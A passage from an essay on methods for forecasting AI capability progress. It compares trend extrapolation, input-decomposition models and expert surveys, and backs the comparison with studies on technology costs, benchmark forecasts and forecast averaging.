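A lasting change in the driver makes the laws much easier to tell apart. If the growth of solar production halved and Wright's law were right, the time trend would forecast a price 26% too low after five years.

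*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of a very similar set of technologies, found that Wright's law forecast slightly better than Moore's, mainly at long range. But forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so knowing how erratic a technology is matters more than choosing the right law.

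The near tie also leaves open whether production causes costs to fall. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) tested this in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* with data from the Second World War, when military demand made American production rise and fall as it rarely does in peacetime. Ford's output of one armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, while the labour needed per car kept falling. Across hundreds of military products, growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

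On that split, halving the growth of experience would slow the fall in costs by about a quarter. Wright's law alone implies it would slow by half, and Moore's law implies no slowdown, so both would have given the wrong answer in the one situation where they disagree.

### Compute against release date

Researchers have tested a similar question on language models, with training compute as the driver. In 2024, David Owen related compute to results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute predicted the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks.

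Pimpale and colleagues then compared compute and release date as predictors of benchmark scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They predicted scores either directly or through one of two measures of general capability. The first was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the second was a single score summarising results on several benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones.

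| Intermediate measure | Typical error from compute (percentage points) | Typical error from release date (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the most accurate forecasts for the best models. In a separate test that covered all models, compute was more accurate, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. Developers release small and large models in the same month, so release date doesn't distinguish between them. But the best models of any month usually combine the newest methods with large training runs, so their release date reflects both compute and algorithms.

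The ranking rests on little data. Few models were the best of their time, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also counted only pretraining compute.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of openly available models to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They then checked whether the estimates held for models from the following quarter. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the estimated score stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. On competition mathematics, too many newer models exceeded it, at least in the earliest comparison.

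Including compute reduced the average error in that share from 3.6 percentage points to 2.2, which was useful but not decisive. Performance in mathematics also depends heavily on post-training, which the compute figures leave out. A quarter is also a short test. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, it gains only 0.12 orders of magnitude in three months, so a line that fits for a quarter could still be far off after three years.

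Both studies test how well compute alone predicts scores. Neither tests a full input-decomposition model, because neither multiplies compute by a separate estimate of algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who leaves out algorithmic improvements should expect to underpredict scores by a growing margin.

### Two methods on the same benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for January 2026, using release date and Elo ratings. Three of their targets were also in AI Digest's survey from around the end of 2024, so their extrapolations can be compared with the survey on nearly the same questions.

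| Benchmark | Extrapolation for January 2026 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The extrapolation was slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is unfair to the extrapolation, which used results from simple agent setups with little tuning. The two methods' errors have the same sign in all three rows, as they mostly did for Wright's and Moore's laws. Both methods missed how much developers would improve at cybersecurity tasks in 2025.

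These three comparisons are weak evidence. A method no better than its rival would win all three one time in eight, and here neither method did. The results also come from the same year and the same few models. Even data on more than 50 technologies were barely enough to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's. No input-decomposition model forecast these scores for the same date. The nearest equivalent, AI 2027's prediction for SWE-bench Verified, was for mid-2025. Epoch AI's backtest compared only different curves fitted to past results, so it didn't test experts or input models.

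### Experts against both kinds of model

Energy costs offer a test of all three structures. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Jing Meng and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts made in various past years against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. Each model had only one driver, either time or the amount of the technology already installed. The experts gave their own estimates.

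The models did better than the experts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' median was also closer for five of the six technologies. But both sets of forecasts overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues caution against generalising from so few technologies over ten years at most, especially since progress in one energy technology often accompanies progress in others.

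Experts can also be too optimistic for a long time. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They attribute such errors to shared information, herding and vested interests. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from those in predictions that had already failed.

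Models may have a smaller advantage in AI than in energy. Farmer and Lafond found that trends in technology costs sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. AI capability measures have shorter histories, and progress on several has already sped up.

### Forecasting the total or its parts

A forecaster who averages past growth gains nothing by splitting it into separate inputs. If the growth rates of investment, hardware and algorithms are each averaged over the same six years, the three averages add up to the average growth of the total. The split changes the forecast only if the forecaster treats some input differently, perhaps by using a longer record for chip prices or assuming a ceiling on spending.

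The econometrician Helmut Lütkepohl showed that if forecasters knew exactly how each part of a total behaved, adding up forecasts of the parts would be at least as accurate as forecasting the total directly. Real forecasters must estimate that behaviour, and when records are short, the extra estimation error can outweigh the extra information. Nagy and colleagues ran into this problem with a law that combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from their comparison.

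In the earlier worked example, independent errors in investment, hardware and algorithms gave total growth a standard deviation of 0.253 orders of magnitude a year. If the forecaster could instead measure the total directly for six years, with yearly shocks that had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average would be 0.2/√6, or 0.082, about a third as large. The errors in investment and algorithms would need a correlation of about −0.96 to offset each other enough to match that.

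The parts become more useful when the forecaster expects one of them to change. If growth is going to differ from its past average by δ a year, a forecaster who extends the old trend misses all of δ. One who adds up the parts and foresees the change has the smaller expected squared error if

δ² > 0.253² − 0.082²

which means a δ of more than 0.24 orders of magnitude a year. Halving the growth of training compute would be enough, because that removes at least 0.28. The end of ever-longer training runs would not, because it removes only about 0.15.

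The forecaster can also keep the measured trend and subtract the expected change. If increases in run length have been adding 0.15 a year, give or take 0.05, and runs are about to stop getting longer, the forecaster would subtract 0.15 from the yearly trend, with the same uncertainty of 0.05.

| Method | Typical error in yearly growth (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Add up separately estimated parts | 0.25 |
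| Extend the old trend | 0.17 |
| Extend the old trend minus 0.15 | 0.10 |

These figures leave out future shocks, which affect all three methods equally. The corrected trend is the most accurate because the forecaster only has to estimate the part that is changing. David Hendry and Kirstin Hubrich proposed a related approach for inflation, in which forecasters include information about the components in a model of the total instead of forecasting every component and adding up the forecasts.

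An input-decomposition model can use what forecasters know about the parts of a total even when the total has no trend to extrapolate. For example, nobody has a trend line for the share of all jobs that AI can do, but records of chip prices go back decades. The model still needs an estimate of the compute requirement, which is usually the part forecasters know least about.

The forecaster also has to decide how the parts of a forecast interact. *The structure of technological learning* examines forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Different but defensible assumptions about how experience spreads between regions, designs and cost components led to materially different projections, even at the same learning rate. AI forecasts have the same problem. In the halved-compute example, changing only the assumed link between compute and algorithms moved the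 date by 3.6 years.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

People can also split a question into parts before answering it. In experiments by Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong, participants estimated unfamiliar quantities either directly or by estimating several factors and multiplying them. Splitting the question improved accuracy when the quantity was very large and participants were very unsure of it. For more ordinary quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

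The compute needed for human-level AI is large and uncertain, which favours splitting the estimate into factors. But splitting works only if people know the parts better than the whole and do not make the same mistake about each one. Someone who guesses each of three factors 20% too low gets a product about half the true value.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* divides forecasting more carefully between expert judgment and historical data. It reports that experts have done poorly when asked directly for the future costs of new technologies, but can judge how complex a design is and how much each installation must be customised. Sievert and colleagues therefore asked experts only for those ratings, then used data on older technologies to convert them into rates of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected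 ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

The AI evidence is less encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' answers about spending and algorithms implied a chance of transformative AI by 2070 about 14 times as high as the one they gave when asked directly. Nobody can score either probability yet, but the superforecasters did not know the parts of the question well, so there was no reason to expect that splitting it would produce a reliable date. A closer equivalent of the geothermal method would be to ask AI researchers which tasks their current models can do, and take the growth rates from measured data.

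### The three structures compared

The table summarizes the error structure of AI forecasts so far. Its entries on bias come from only a few models and groups of forecasters.

| | Input-decomposition models | Trend extrapolation | Surveys and panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Growth too slow in the 2020 and 2023 models; too fast in AI 2027 | Too slow for METR's time horizon since 2024 | Mostly too slow; mixed among optimistic groups |
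| Spread | Often decades, but too narrow if the modeller fixes inputs | Too narrow from an ordinary regression; much wider if shocks accumulate | Individual ranges sometimes too narrow; wide disagreement between people |
| Skew | Long late tail, from slow growth and ceilings | Late tail, shorter for near targets | Late tail, including a chance that the milestone never arrives this century |
| Growth with distance | In proportion to time if a growth rate is wrong; faster with feedback | Between the square root of time and in proportion to time | Hardly tested beyond three years |
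| Response to a trend break | Can anticipate it, if an input causes it and the forecaster foresees the change | Misses it, then takes a year or two to recognise it | Can react to news within days, but many people may overreact together |

The late tail also appears outside input models. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 (five months earlier) to September 2027 (18 months later). Their interval for matching human experts on RE-Bench ran until 2033, but AI passed that level by the end of 2025, about a year before their central date.

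The structures differ most in how they respond to a trend break. An input model could have predicted faster progress from an investment boom, but only if the modeller had foreseen the boom, and the modellers of 2020 and 2023 did not foresee all of it.

### Whether averaging helps

If no structure is clearly best, forecasters can average their forecasts. When two forecasts are unbiased and equally accurate, the typical error of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of either one, by the earlier formula for correlated errors. If one method is less accurate, an equally weighted average can be worse than the better method alone.

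| Correlation of errors | Error of the average if both are equally accurate | Error of the average if one method's errors are 50% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.22 |

(An error of 1 is that of the better method alone.)

Unequal weights would help if the forecaster knew which method was better. In the last column, the best weight for the weaker method falls to zero once the correlation reaches two thirds. But the AI record is too short to estimate such weights, and Sarma and colleagues note that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers relative to superforecasters. An equal average at least keeps the forecaster from relying entirely on the worst method.

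When two forecasts err in the same direction, their average can't be more accurate than the better one, because it falls between them. Averaging the extrapolation with the AI Digest survey gives 87.5% for SWE-bench Verified, 64% for Cybench and 0.92 for RE-Bench. In each case, one of the two methods was closer than the average. For the energy technologies whose costs both experts and models overestimated, averaging the expert and model medians would also have left the forecast too high.

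The methods that show a shift toward earlier dates are not fully independent. Experts read the trend lines, and modellers use the same trend lines to set their compute requirements. Costa calculates that the measurements in his audit are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources. A shift that appears in all three structures may therefore mostly reflect the same evidence, which would weaken Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods.

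Averaging helps more when the methods disagree for a known reason. In the wartime data, a forecaster who expected experience to grow half as fast could have averaged Wright's forecast of a 50% slowdown with Moore's forecast of no slowdown. The result, a 25% slowdown, is what the roughly equal split between experience and time implies. If AI compute growth slowed sharply, a trend line and a model tied closely to compute might likewise err in opposite directions. While compute keeps growing at its old rate, the two will mostly agree, and averaging them will do little.

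The forecaster also has to choose whether to average dates or growth rates. Suppose a target is 6 orders of magnitude away, and one method puts growth at 1.5 orders of magnitude a year while another puts it at 0.5. The target is then 4 years away by the first method and 12 by the second, for an average of 8 years. Averaging the growth rates instead gives 1 order of magnitude a year, which puts the target 6 years away. If both methods estimate the same steady growth rate, it makes more sense to average the rates, because averaging the dates gives extra weight to the slower forecast. If they describe different possible futures, such as one with a funding crisis and one without, it is better to keep both dates and give each a probability, because a single average hides the fact that there are two possible outcomes.
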